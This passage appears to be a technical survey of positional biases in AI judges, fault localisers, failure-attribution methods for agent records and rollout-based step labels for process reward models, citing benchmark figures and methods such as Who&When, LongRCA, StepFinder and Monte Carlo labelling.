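A critic may favour a certain position in its input, such as the first item, whatever appears there. The best evidence for this comes from judges that compare two candidate answers. An experimenter can swap the answers and see whether the judge picks the same answer again or the same position.

### Order effects between two answers

In *FormalRewardBench*, Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues (2026) ran this test on 250 pairs of proofs in Lean 4, a formal language whose proofs a computer can check. Each pair contained a correct proof and a faulty one, and each judge saw the pair in both orders. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the correct proof 85.0% of the time when it came first and 69.7% when it came second. For DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a small model trained to write Lean proofs, the figures were 94.9% and 9.8%.

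Ulusan and colleagues also report how often each judge was right in both orders. Subtracting that figure from the accuracy in each order shows how often the judge chose the same position twice, even though the proofs had changed places:

| Judge | Right when correct proof is first | Right when correct proof is second | Chose first position both times | Chose second position both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
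| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85.0% | 69.7% | 25.2% | 9.9% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 94.9% | 9.8% | 85.5% | 0.4% |
| GPT-4o | 45.7% | 53.4% | 22.6% | 30.3% |
| Selene-1-70B | 50.0% | 60.4% | 5.6% | 16.0% |
| RISE-Judge-7B | 33.2% | 58.4% | 1.2% | 26.4% |

DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B barely compared the proofs. Claude Opus 4.5 gave the same verdict in both orders for about two-thirds of the pairs, and in the rest it mostly favoured whichever proof came first. Selene-1-70B and RISE-Judge-7B, two models trained as judges, clearly favoured whichever came second.

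GPT-4o also seems to favour the second proof, but the evidence is weak. It chose the second position in both orders for roughly 76 pairs and the first position in both orders for roughly 57, a difference that chance could produce. The researchers also sampled the judges' answers at a temperature of 1.0, which adds randomness, so GPT-4o might have chosen differently for some pairs even if the order had stayed the same.

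Order can matter even when a reward model scores only one answer at a time. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, gave five reward models questions that listed the possible answers in a sentence, and moved the correct option from first to last. The scored response stayed the same. Four models were more accurate overall when the correct option came first. The fifth, an older model built on DeBERTa, strongly favoured the last option.

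The size of the effect depended on the material. For the reward model Skywork-Llama-8B, the gap between placing the correct option first and placing it last was 24.3 percentage points on grade-school mathematics but zero on BigBench, a collection of varied reasoning tasks. Fein and colleagues then found and removed a direction in each model's activations that separated "correct option first" from "correct option last". On the mathematics questions, this cut the DeBERTa model's gap from 37.2 points to 8.7, but Skywork-Llama-8B's gap fell only from 24.3 to 19.1.

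### Why steps are different

Neither study shows that a critic favours certain steps within one output. Swapping two proofs leaves both intact, but a step depends on the steps before it. If step 7 of the theatre solution moved up to third place, its 48.8 would come from an equation the solution hadn't yet reached, so a critic would be right to object to it.

A judge's preference for the first answer it reads doesn't predict whether it will blame a step too early or too late in a solution. If it is similarly lenient towards the first steps, it would tend to miss errors there and blame a later step. Closer scrutiny of those steps could instead lead it to blame one that comes before the actual error.

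### Moving functions around in a program

Programs allow a better test, because a developer can usually reorder the functions in a file without changing what the program does. In *Order Matters!*, Rafi, Chen and colleagues (2024) used 501 real faults from Java projects and 207 from Python projects. They gave a model a failing test, the error trace and a list of the functions that ran during the test, and asked it to rank the ten most suspicious functions. They kept the functions the same each time but changed their order.

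The researchers measured each order by how far it departed from a "perfect" one, which put the faulty function first and the others in the order in which the program called them. The measure, Kendall's tau, compares every pair of functions:

τ = (C − D)/(C + D),

where C is the number of pairs in the same order as in the perfect list and D is the number in the opposite order. The perfect list has τ = 1, a random one has τ near 0, and a fully reversed one, with the faulty function last, has τ = −1.

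GPT-4o mini ranked the faulty function as the top suspect for 57.4% of the Java faults when that function came first in the list, but for only 19.4% when the list was reversed. Its accuracy on the Python faults fell from about 33% to 2.6% with the same reversal. DeepSeek-V3 showed a similar decline. Both models date from 2024, so these figures are mainly of historical interest.

GPT-4o mini's accuracy on the Java faults fell sharply at first, to 26.1% at τ = 0.5. It was about 21% in a random order, little better than in the reversed one. So the model seems to have strongly favored the top of the list, without treating the bottom much worse than the middle. Some of the drop may have another cause, because shuffling also destroys the order of the calls. When Rafi and colleagues listed the functions by how directly the failing test called them, without using the location of the fault, accuracy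 was 34.9%.

GPT-4o mini may also have partly copied the order of the list into its ranking. When the researchers sorted the list with DepGraph, a specialised fault-finding tool, the model's top suspect was right for 48.3% of the Java faults. DepGraph's own top suspect was right for 59.7%, so although the model benefited from the tool's order, its reranking made the top suspect less accurate.

### Splitting the input

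Rafi and colleagues then split the list into segments. GPT-4o mini ranked the functions in the first segment, then received each later segment along with its latest ranking and updated the ranking. The table shows how often its final top-ranked function was correct for the Java faults.

| Functions per segment | Faulty function first | Faulty function last | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole list at once | 57.4% | 19.4% | 38.0 |
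| 50 | 55.5% | 33.9% | 21.6 |
| 30 | 52.1% | 34.9% | 17.2 |
| 20 | 49.3% | 37.1% | 12.2 |
| 10 | 43.3% | 42.1% | 1.2 |

Small segments closed the gap by more than doubling accuracy when the faulty function came last and lowering it when the function came first. The improvement is the more useful result because a developer doesn't know which function is faulty and so can't put it first. Using small segments also requires more calls to the model.

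Segments of ten may introduce a slight preference for the end. At that size, the faulty function made the top ten for 72.3% of the Java faults when it came last and 67.5% when it came first, possibly because a function in the first segment has to survive every later update, while one in the last segment goes through only one.

The models might have recognised these well-known faults from their training data, so the researchers renamed the functions to check. With segments of 50, accuracy was still 50.5% with the faulty function first and 30.3% with it last, so recognition is unlikely to explain the effect.

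### Newer models and longer files

In *Assessing the Impact of Code Changes on the Fault Localizability*, Haroon, Khan and colleagues (2025) tested ten models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5. They inserted simple one-line faults into each quarter of Java and Python programs and asked for the number of the faulty line. Of the faults the models located, 56% were in the first quarter and 6% in the last. These figures pool all ten models, so they don't show how strongly the newest one favoured the start.

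They also shuffled the functions in Java programs and reported that accuracy fell by 83%. That figure probably overstates the effect of order, because they shuffled only programs in which the model had already found the fault. A model that finds a fault half the time would miss it in half of repeat attempts even on the unchanged program. Running the original programs again would have shown how much of the drop came from the new order.

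Both experiments measure whether a model finds the fault, but an early or late bias also depends on where the model points when it is wrong. Sovrano, Bauer and Bacchelli (2025) examined this directly in *Large Language Models for In-File Vulnerability Localization*. They took 15 security flaws from real software and moved the code containing each one through files of 4,000 to 25,000 characters, 500 characters at a time. They filled the rest of each file with other code, mostly from the same file or project. Six models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, had to quote the faulty line.

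The models found fewer flaws towards the end of the longer files. Their wrong answers were spread fairly evenly through files of 4,000 and 8,000 characters, but in files of 16,000 and 25,000 characters they clustered near the start, mostly within the first 6,000 characters.

This is good evidence of early blame because the flaws were spread evenly through the files, so a random wrong guess would fall before the flaw about half the time. In a file of 25,000 characters, about three-quarters of the flaws lie beyond the first 6,000, so a wrong answer there would usually be too early. The models missed late flaws more often, which makes the true share of early answers even higher. But the test used only 15 flaws, and all six models are now old.

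Sovrano and colleagues suggest that the models learned this bias from real code. In their collection of 794 vulnerable files, most flaws were in the first 10,000 characters. A critic that favors that part of the file will do well on typical files, and its bias will show only when a flaw is later in the file.

Splitting these files into smaller pieces increased the share of flaws found by an average of 37% relative to the original rate, but it also caused more false alarms. A line that inserts a user's text into a database query looks dangerous if the code that makes the text safe is in another piece. Splitting a chain of reasoning would cause the same problem, because a step can look unjustified without the earlier steps that support it.

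Position may matter less in short pieces of code. *SoK* (2025), a study of security problems in AI coding tools, found no significant effect of a flaw's position within a single function. That fits the even spread of wrong answers in the shorter files. But length can't be the whole explanation, because in the shortest quarter of Rafi and colleagues' Java prompts, which listed six functions on average, accuracy still fell from 79.0% to 43.9% when the order was reversed.

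### Errors in the middle of long documents

Researchers reported in 2023 that language models tend to use information at the beginning and end of a long input better than information in the middle. This pattern, known as "lost in the middle", no longer holds for every model. *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 could extract a planted fact almost perfectly wherever it appeared in the input. But Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy on questions that required an inference fell to nearly 50% when the fact was in the middle. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026), MiMo-v2-Flash solved 96% of tasks at the end of an input of about 64,000 tokens and 8% of those in the middle.

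Those studies tested finding facts and solving tasks. For error detection, *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026) divided financial documents into three parts and found that models detected errors best in the last part, second best in the first, and worst in the middle. The errors in the three parts may also have differed in difficulty.

Huang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Long-form RewardBench*, controlled for such differences. They generated responses of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens and made two versions of each, one with a false statement or a harmful phrase and the other with a true or harmless counterpart at the same place. A reward model passed if it preferred the sound version. The researchers varied the position of the insertion and the length of the response across 7,200 pairs.

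GPT-4o did worst when the error was in the middle and became less accurate as responses grew longer. A small Skywork reward model was less affected by length but was most accurate on errors near the end. Huang and colleagues suggest that this late bias comes from its training, because the two texts in each training pair begin with the same instruction and differ only after it. Both models date from 2024.

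A weak spot in the middle doesn't by itself bias blame toward early or late steps, because a critic that overlooks an error there could blame a step near the start, blame one near the end, or report no error. Huang and colleagues' test required only a preference between two responses, so it can't distinguish these outcomes.

### The same test for reasoning

Huang and colleagues left reasoning out of this experiment because an inserted error would disrupt the logic of the steps around it. An evaluator could avoid this problem by joining the ten-step theatre solution to four correct ten-step solutions of unrelated problems and numbering all fifty steps as one output. The five solutions could then appear in any order, with each one kept intact.

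The faulty multiplication would then be at step 4, 14, 24, 34 or 44, depending on the position of the theatre solution. The 48.8 would always appear three steps later, so the error would be equally visible within its own solution. The order of the other four solutions should also vary, so that none is always near the start or the end. A critic that stops at the 48.8 would be three steps late in every version. If its deviation changed with the order, something other than the theatre solution's content would be affecting it.

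False alarms alone would still make early blame more common when the error came later. Under the scanning formula, a false-alarm rate of 3% per step would produce early blame in 9% of outputs when the error is at step 4 and in 73% when it is at step 44.

A second set of outputs, with the theatre solution corrected, would separate this effect from a preference for certain positions. For each solution, the evaluator would calculate how often the critic blamed one of its steps, counting only outputs in which the critic had blamed nothing earlier. A critic that scans forward without favouring any position should reject the same solution at about the same rate wherever it appears. If the critic rejects a solution much more often when it comes first than when it comes last, the critic favours the start. Repeating each order several times would show how much the answers vary by chance, which Haroon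 and colleagues did not check in their shuffling experiment.

This design would test an error's position within a long output, but not its depth within a single argument. An error near the end of an argument also has fewer later steps that could expose it, so inserting harmless steps before and after the error would be a closer test.

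## Finding the faulty step in long agent records

A team of agents planned a three-day trip to Fort Lauderdale on a budget of $1,200. One agent found an apartment at $317 a night but recorded that as the total for two nights. A checking agent approved the budget. Near the end, a managing agent corrected a separate arithmetic mistake but did not correct the price. In the finished plan, flights cost $596 and lodging cost $634, which together already exceeded the budget.

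This run from LongRCA Bench lasted 223 steps, and the reference error is at step 73. The search result didn't state that the price was per night, so nothing near the error looks wrong, and the mistake that the manager corrected is easier to notice and blame. Even a careful critic could miss by one step, because step 73 records the first of five apartments, all misread in the same way, and the team chose the one in step 74.

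In a record this long, the direction of a critic's misses may depend on how it searches.

### Three ways to search a record

In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave failure attribution its current form and built the Who&When benchmark to test it. The benchmark contains 184 records of agent teams that failed to answer difficult questions. An algorithm assembled the teams in 126 of the records, none longer than ten steps. The other 58 records have between 5 and 130 steps and come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed team of five agents.

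Three experts spent about 84 hours marking the decisive error in each record. An error is decisive if correcting it, and adjusting the later steps to match, would turn the failure into a success. If several errors qualify, the earliest is the reference.

The researchers tested three procedures:

- **All at once:** the model reads the whole record and names a step.
- **Step by step:** the model reads one step after another and stops at the first one it considers a mistake.
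- **Binary search:** the model decides which half of the record contains the mistake, reads only that half, and repeats this until one step remains.

The table shows how often GPT-4o found the exact step, with and without the correct answer to the team's question.

| | Short records, with answer | Short records, without | Long records, with answer | Long records, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 12.5% | 13.5% | 5.3% | 3.5% |
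| Step by step | 25.5% | 15.3% | 7.0% | 8.8% |
| Binary search | 24.0% | 16.6% | 6.9% | 6.9% |
| Random step | 19.1% | 19.1% | 4.2% | 4.2% |

Reading everything at once found the faulty step less often than guessing did on the short records, though the gap could be due to chance. But it was the best way to find the responsible agent, succeeding in 51% to 55% of records, compared with 26% to 35% for the step-by-step scan.

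Current models do much better. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, prompted Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6. The models found the exact step in 42.9% to 52.4% of short records and 25.0% to 39.3% of long ones. The percentages suggest that the test used 63 short records and 28 long ones, which would make Opus 4.8's lead over Opus 5 on the long records a single record. The long records averaged 29 steps, compared with about 50 in the full hand-designed set, so the test probably left out many of the longest.

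### Which way each procedure should err

A critic that scans step by step can blame too early if it rejects a sound step, or too late if it lets the real error pass. Even rare false alarms add up over a long run. In LongRCA Bench, the reference error is at roughly step 79 on average. For an error at that step, the scanning formula predicts early blame in 54% of runs if the critic wrongly rejects just 1% of sound steps.

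In a binary search, the first wrong choice determines whether the final answer is too early or too late. If the error is in the first half and the model picks the second, its answer will be too late whatever it chooses afterwards. Searching a run of 145 steps takes seven or eight choices, so a model that gets 90% of them right would find the faulty step less than half the time. Because symptoms appear after their cause, wrong choices might favour the later half.

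A model that reads the whole record at once has no such built-in bias. It can see both the cause and the symptoms, so whether it errs early or late depends on what it looks for. It may favour early steps if the prompt asks for the root cause, or late ones if there is an obvious failure near the end.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues reported how far predicted steps were from the reference steps, but not whether they came before or after them. On the long records, their results imply that 40% of the misses were within five steps of the reference when GPT-4o read everything at once, compared with 28% for the step-by-step scan and 31% for binary search. The larger misses could come from the scan stopping too soon or binary search choosing the wrong half early on, but they could also come from blaming steps that are much too late.

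LongRCA Bench (Zhang, Feng and colleagues) offers a better clue because it reports accuracy by the number of steps between the reference step and the end of the run. The table covers 177 web-browsing runs, averaging 59 steps, and shows how often each procedure came within five steps of the reference step. The model was DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

| Steps from the reference to the end | All at once | Step by step | Binary search |
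|---|---|---|---|
| 2–9 | 57.1% | 42.9% | 8.2% |
| 16–33 | 38.7% | 29.0% | 19.4% |
| 34–62 | 16.7% | 18.2% | 31.8% |

A random guess would come that close roughly 10% to 19% of the time. Reading everything at once did far better than guessing when the error was near the end, but no better when it was near the start, which suggests that the model tended to name late steps. Binary search shows the reverse pattern. When the error is within nine steps of the end, nearly every answer that misses by more than five steps must be too early, so the model must usually have chosen the earlier steps.

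Binary search followed the same pattern on the 685 travel-planning runs. It came within five steps of the error in 2.2% of cases when the error was near the end and 16.2% when it was far from the end. But on a set of service tasks, it was most accurate for errors in the middle group, and in coding runs it almost never found the faulty step. The early preference may therefore depend on the task as well as the procedure.

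The step-by-step results also limit how much false alarms can explain. To come within five steps of an error near the end of a browsing run, the scan had to accept more than 40 steps before flagging one. It did so in at least 43% of those runs, so if its false alarms were independent, it wrongly flagged no more than about 2% of sound steps. Its lower accuracy on errors near the start is consistent with a lenient critic that accepts the error and flags a later step.

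Direct counts of other judges' misses show mixed results. *Auditing Failure Attribution* found mostly late misses, but guessing would give about the same proportion. In the longer airline runs that Naagarajan and Streif studied, GPT-4o named one of the first two steps at least 1.6 times as often as uniform guessing would. This shows a clear preference for early steps, although the judge and the labels used different definitions of the error.

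### Following an error back to its source

Several newer methods try to separate the step that introduced an error from the steps that passed it on.

ECHO, the method in *Where Did It All Go Wrong?* (Banerjee, Nair and Borogovac, 2025), summarises steps more briefly the further they are from the step being examined. It keeps the neighbouring steps in full, key decisions from two or three steps away, brief outcomes from four to six steps away, and only milestones from the rest. Three analysts, all the same model but with different instructions, such as to be cautious or sceptical, then each name a step, and a vote weighted by their stated confidence decides the answer. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ECHO found the exact step in 27% to 29% of records in both parts of Who&When.

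Because the analysts are the same model, they may share a bias that voting can't cancel. The summaries may add another, because ECHO extracts them by matching patterns in the text, including error messages and stated conclusions. A summary of distant steps could omit an inconspicuous mistake but keep its visible symptom.

*FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) first has a model describe how the task should go, without seeing the agents' intermediate steps. This is meant to keep the agents' flawed reasoning from shaping the standard they are judged by. FALAT then picks out suspicious steps and labels whether a later step builds on an earlier one, corrects it or introduces a new error. If a step only builds on a corrupted one, FALAT moves the blame back to the step where the error began.

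For each remaining candidate, the model considers whether correcting the step would fix the final answer. It then compares the chosen step with up to two neighbours on each side. FALAT's best results were 46.0% on short records and 29.1% on long ones, each with a different model. In tests with GPT-5.4 Mini, removing the relation labels lowered the scores by 4.7 points on short records and 3.4 on long ones, while removing the layered summaries lowered them by 10.3 and 5.0. The relation labels, which are meant to separate sources from carriers, therefore account for only part of the gain.

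A critic can also go too far back when it traces an error to the start of a chain of steps. *DeFA* (2026) describes a Who&When record in which one agent retrieves a table of film rankings at step 12, another uses it to compare two rankings at step 16, and step 19 gives the resulting count. The reference answer for the faulty step is step 16. A critic that blamed the wrong count at step 19 would be three steps late, and one that blamed the retrieval at step 12 would be four steps early.

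In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) trace information backwards from the failed result and separately look for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress. Their method improved on the best earlier step accuracy by 4.40 points on the short records and by 3.45 points, or two of the 58 records, on the long ones.

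### Scores on longer runs

These methods find far fewer errors in LongRCA Bench, where the median run has 145 steps. The table gives exact-step accuracy for DeepSeek-V4-Flash on all 1,140 runs and for two stronger models on a sample of 200. The sample has 40 runs from each of five sources, so its scores aren't directly comparable with those for the full set.

| Method | All runs, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Sample, GPT-5.6 Sol | Sample, Kimi K3 |
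|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 7.6% | 17.0% | 11.0% |
| Step by step | 5.3% | 13.0% | 9.5% |
| Binary search | 3.4% | 15.5% | 12.0% |
| ECHO | 13.2% | 18.5% | 20.5% |
| FALAT | 2.8% | 14.0% | 18.0% |
| RCTA | 24.1% | 30.0% | 31.5% |

FALAT came last on the full set but did much better with the stronger models. It relies on the model's judgement at nearly every stage, so a weak model can introduce errors at many points.

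RCTA, the method that Zhang, Feng and colleagues propose, has the highest score in every column but still misses more than two-thirds of the reference steps. Some of those misses may be due to disputed labels, since the human annotators often chose different steps. RCTA's answers also vary from one attempt to the next. Over three attempts at the same 30 runs, its accuracy was 26.7%, 30.0% and 43.3%, and any two attempts named the same step in only 50% to 57% of runs.

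### Errors inherited from an instruction

RCTA's main addition is a check on whether an agent made an error or received it from someone else. The method splits the record into segments, and a model summarises each one and flags suspicious steps. RCTA then retrieves the original text of up to 80 of these steps. If the agent in a suspicious step was carrying out or checking work, RCTA adds the nearest earlier message instructing that agent.

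The model compares the instruction with what the agent did. It should blame the instruction if the error was already there and the agent followed it, and the agent's step if the agent departed from the instruction or added an error of its own.

In one coding run, the instruction at step 27 asked for a new parser but didn't say to connect it to the function that needed it. RCTA was the only one of the six methods compared to identify step 27 as the faulty step, and it did so with all four models. Zhang, Feng and colleagues chose this example to illustrate the method, so it doesn't show how often the check helps.

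A separate, more informative test used 41 runs in which the step labelled as faulty was an instruction to another agent. RCTA found that step in 51.2% of them, compared with 24.4% when the researchers withheld the earlier instructions. On 39 runs that contained instructions but had the error elsewhere, withholding them made no difference to accuracy. The check also cannot be applied when a log records no instructions, as in the other 120 runs in the sample.

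For these 41 runs, the researchers also report signed errors. RCTA's answers were 24.0 steps late on average, and 32.4 steps late without the instructions. The published percentages imply the following counts, with one unusable answer in each condition:

| | Early | Exact | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| With earlier instructions | 3 | 21 | 16 |
| Without them | 6 | 10 | 24 |

Most of the additional answers that RCTA got right when it saw the instructions would otherwise have been late. But the share of its misses that were late did not fall. It was 84% with the instructions and 80% without them.

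Those figures also don't establish a preference for late steps. In the coding and terminal tasks that supplied these runs, the reference step is on average about a quarter of the way through, so a random wrong answer would fall after it about 75% of the time. With only 19 misses, 84% is too close to 75% to count as evidence of a bias.

### The claim that judges blame symptoms

Researchers often say that judges mistake the later symptoms of an error for its cause. Rafi, Kim and colleagues make this claim and cite Who&When, but the distances published in Who&When don't distinguish early misses from late ones. Liao, Zhai and colleagues illustrate the problem with a diagram of a failed run. The reported results for ECHO and FALAT count answers within one to five steps of the reference step, but they don't separate early answers from late ones either.

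For these methods, the claim therefore rests on argument and examples. Higher accuracy doesn't confirm it, because correcting early misses would also raise accuracy. Researchers who have kept their predictions could settle the question without running another model, by comparing the signed deviations of those predictions with the deviations that guessing would produce on the same records.

### A built-in preference for early steps

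Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *StepFinder*, treat late blame as a known problem and correct for it directly. StepFinder is a small neural network that reads a numerical representation of each step and gives the step an error score. It then adds a term for how abruptly the record changes and a penalty that grows with position. For step t in a record of T steps, the final score is

score(t) = ℓₜ + βΔₜ − γ(t − 1)/(T − 1),

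where ℓₜ is the network's error score, Δₜ measures the change, and β and γ set the weights of the two additions. The first step gets no penalty and the last gets the full γ. The researchers set γ to 0.4 for the short Who&When records and 0.75 for the long ones. If two steps otherwise score the same, the probability that the network assigns to the first step of a record is about 1.5 times that of the last step with the lower weight, and 2.1 times with the higher one.

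The penalty raised accuracy from 27.0% to 29.6% on the 126 short records and from 20.1% to 23.0% on the 58 long ones, gains of about three and two records. Zhu, Wu and colleagues say that models tend to blame late steps when they judge steps by their content, but they don't report signed errors with and without the penalty, which would test this claim.

The gain could also come from learning where errors fall in this benchmark. The researchers searched for the best weights separately for each part of Who&When, and accuracy on the benchmark peaked around the values they used. If they used the test records to choose those values, the weights may partly reflect where the labeled errors fall in those records.

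On the short records, a rule based only on position, always choosing the second step, comes within 3.6 points of StepFinder. A preference for early steps would also hurt performance on records that go wrong late, such as LongRCA's travel-planning runs, where the reference faulty step is on average about 60% of the way through.

Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues also tested a penalty that grows with position. They object that it pushes blame earlier regardless of which earlier step the later ones depend on. In the film example, such a penalty favours step 12 over step 16 even though the table is not the error.

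### Knowing the step and naming it

A judge might fail because it doesn't detect the faulty step, or because it detects the step but names another. Zheng, Wu and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities by looking inside seven small open models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters.

They ran each model on the Who&When records and saved its activations at the last token of every step. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of the activations, to distinguish the steps labelled faulty from the others. To find the faulty step in a new record, they scored every step with the probe and picked the one with the highest score.

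The table gives the range of exact-step accuracy across the seven models. The first column uses whichever of three prompts worked best for each model.

| | Best prompt | Probe | Grafting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short records | 11.1–23.8% | 36.5–47.6% | 22.2–38.1% |
| Long records | 3.6–17.9% | 17.9–28.6% | 10.7–28.6% |

The best probe on short records, trained on a 7-billion-parameter model, came within a few points of GPT-5.6's prompted scores. Zheng, Wu and colleagues call the difference between the probes' results and the models' answers a "knows-but-won't-say" gap.

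The researchers used grafting to test whether the hidden information can improve the model's answers. Attention heads are parts of a model that select which earlier text to use. The researchers first looked for the heads whose attention most often fell on the faulty step in the training records. On a new record, grafting combines these heads' attention to choose a step, then pushes the model's output towards that step's number. Grafting beat the best prompt for every model on both sets of records.

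So the models contain signals that predict the label better than their answers do, but those signals may not indicate which step caused the failure. The prompted models received only instructions, while the probe learned from labelled records. It could have learned what the annotators counted as decisive, which agents usually make mistakes and where the mistakes usually occur.

Telling a judge how the annotators define the faulty step can by itself make a large difference to its score. It did when Naagarajan and Streif told a judge which step to name if an agent gives up. A judge that uses another definition can score badly even if it identifies what went wrong.

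Position is another possible explanation. A model's activations can carry information about position in the text, so a probe could learn to favor the second step. Always choosing that step scores lower than the probes on short records, but combining position with the agent's name might come closer. Position could also affect grafting, because a head that always attended to the second step would often match the training labels and so could be selected as one that locates the error.

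Zheng, Wu and colleagues compare their probes with prompts, but not with a classifier given only the step number and the agent. They also trained a separate probe at two points in every layer, which gives dozens of probes for each model. If they used the test records to choose the best one, some of its correct answers could be due to luck, especially with only 28 long records.

However, the probe can't be finding errors by their later symptoms, because these models process text from left to right and the activations at the end of a step contain no information from later steps. If the probe still works after accounting for position and agent, some errors must leave a trace in the activations at the step where they occur, before anything visible goes wrong.

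To check this, researchers could train a probe on Who&When and test it on runs whose errors are mostly near the end. If the probe had mainly learned position, its answers there would be far too early. *Auditing Failure Attribution* also compares a classifier that reads every step so far with one that reads only the current step. Adding a third classifier that is given only the step number and the agent's name would show how much of the probe's accuracy requires reading the record.

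## Step labels from sampled continuations, and the reward models trained on them

A process reward model (PRM) learns from labelled steps, which people are slow to produce. Many developers therefore use rollout labelling, also called Monte Carlo estimation, which needs only problems with known answers. A model called the completer receives a solution up to a certain step and finishes it several times. If any of these continuations reaches the right answer, developers usually label the step correct.

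This procedure measures whether the completer can still reach the correct answer from a given step, without checking the step itself. The result depends on the completer as well as the step, so the labelled error can fall before or after the real one. A process reward model (PRM) trained on such labels may learn to misplace errors in the same way.

### How the labels are made

To label step 4 of the theatre solution, a program gives the completer steps 1 to 4, samples eight continuations and counts how many end with 56 child tickets. The estimated score of step t is

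ĉₜ = (1/k) Σᵢ J(rᵢ, a*),

where k is the number of continuations, rᵢ is one of them, a* is the known answer, and J is 1 if the continuation reaches that answer and 0 if it doesn't. A soft label is this fraction. A hard label is 1 if at least one continuation succeeds and 0 if none does.

*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) checks the steps in order, stops at the first step from which no sampled continuation succeeds, and labels that step as the error. A ten-step solution can need 80 continuations.

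Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, found that passing a step if at least one of eight continuations succeeded worked better than stricter rules. The trained PRMs became less accurate as the required share of successes rose.

### Why a label lands too late or too early

Suppose the completer corrects the faulty multiplication in step 4 and reaches the right answer in 20% of its continuations. The chance that at least one of eight succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁸, or about 83%, so the program will usually mark step 4 correct and place the error later. If the chance of recovery stays at 20% after every later step, the label will be about five steps late on average, provided the solution is long enough.

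A weak completer causes the opposite mistake. If it solves the problem only 10% of the time from a correct step, all eight continuations fail with probability 0.9⁸, or about 43%, and the program marks the step as wrong. In the theatre solution, the three correct steps before the error would all pass only 18% of the time, so the label would be too early 82% of the time. This assumes that the steps pass or fail independently, which is a safer assumption here than it was for critics' false alarms because the program draws new continuations for every step. But a completer usually succeeds more often from later steps, so 82% is probably too high.

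Changing the rule trades one mistake for the other:

| A step passes with at least | Wrong step passes (20% recovery) | Sound step fails (10% success) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 success in 4 | 59% | 66% |
| 1 success in 8 | 83% | 43% |
| 1 success in 16 | 97% | 19% |
| 2 successes in 8 | 50% | 81% |

The middle column describes a problem that is easy for the completer, and the last column describes a hard one. A data set that mixes the two will contain both late and early labels, regardless of the number of samples.

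With unlimited samples, the one-success rule would mark the first step from which the completer can never recover. Like TraceElephant's point of inevitable failure, that step can come well after the first false step. Late labels therefore result partly from what the method measures, and more sampling won't remove them.

### Comparing the labels with human ones

Ding and colleagues compared rollout labels with the human labels in ProcessBench. Their four completers were two Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and two Qwen mathematics models, with 1.5 and 7 billion. Each completer wrote eight continuations per step. It also attempted each problem 16 times from scratch, and they called its success rate on these attempts "self-confidence".

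Early labels were concentrated on problems that the completer rarely solved. With the stronger Qwen model as the completer, late labels were mostly on problems that it usually solved, which fits the idea that it was repairing the errors. With Llama, late labels were spread more evenly.

However, these groups contain more than misplaced errors. The researchers gave sound solutions an error location of infinity, so a false alarm on a sound solution counted as early, and an error that the labels missed completely counted as late.

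A narrower comparison included only problems that the completer solved at least 75% of the time, and only labels that marked an error at the wrong step. Most of these labels were late, and they became rarer with distance from the real error. That result is almost bound to occur, because a completer that succeeds 75% of the time from a sound step will fail all eight attempts only about once in 65,000 times, so early labels should be very rare. The finding supports the explanation for late labels, but it doesn't show that rollout labels are late in general.

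### Correcting the labels

Ding and colleagues first drop the problems that the completer rarely solves, which should remove most early labels. On the rest, they accept solutions with the right answer as sound and sample continuations only for those with a wrong answer. They then soften the labels just before the labelled error, because the real error is often nearby. For those steps, the label becomes

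min(ĉₜ/S, 1),

where S is the completer's success rate from scratch. Earlier steps keep their hard labels.

Suppose the completer solves the theatre problem 80% of the time from scratch. It succeeds in two of eight continuations from step 4, one of eight from step 5 and none from step 6. With hard labels, steps 4 and 5 would both count as correct. The softened labels are 0.25/0.8 = 0.31 and 0.125/0.8 = 0.16, so the PRM learns to give both steps low scores. But softening changes only the labels of the two steps before the labelled error, so if that error were step 7, step 4 would keep its label of 1.

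Dividing by S prevents a weaker completer from lowering the labels of sound steps merely because it often fails. If none of the continuations from a sound step succeed, though, the result is still zero.

By the researchers' measure, the cleaning reduced the share of noisy data from 56.2% to 19.1% with the larger Llama model and from 51.8% to 29.4% with the larger Qwen model. The PRM they trained scored an average F1 of 59.1 on ProcessBench, up from 19.9. The lower score came from the same Qwen model before PRM training, when it was prompted to act as a critic, so the gain combines the effects of training on step labels and of cleaning them. A better comparison used 100,000 training samples with and without the cleaning, and added supervision from a larger model in both cases. Cleaning the data raised the score from 52.5 to 60.8.

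Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) address recovery more directly in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*. A second language model reads each successful continuation and checks whether it succeeded by explicitly revising the step under test. If so, the continuation counts as a failure. In the theatre example, if both successful continuations from step 4 explicitly replace 2,148 with 2,184, no successes remain and step 4 becomes the labelled error. A continuation that uses the right product without mentioning the correction could still count as a success.

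When a completer fails after a sound step, its failure is weak evidence about that step, so Xie and colleagues deal with early labels during training. They train a PRM on the corrected labels and compare its scores with them. Where the two differ by more than a set threshold, the PRM's score replaces the label, and training starts again. They repeat this three times, lowering the threshold from 0.3 to 0.1. The method relies on the PRM being right more often than the label when the two disagree strongly. The researchers think this is likely once the first correction has removed much of the noise.

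The first correction raised the PRM's average ProcessBench F1 from 30.4 to 44.3, and the repeated training raised it to 57.4.

### What the PRMs learn from them

The next table shows how often PRMs trained from 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics models located the exact error in flawed solutions and accepted sound ones. The first four rows and the last come from Zhang, Zheng and colleagues. The amount of training data varied widely, so comparing the rows doesn't isolate the effect of the labels.

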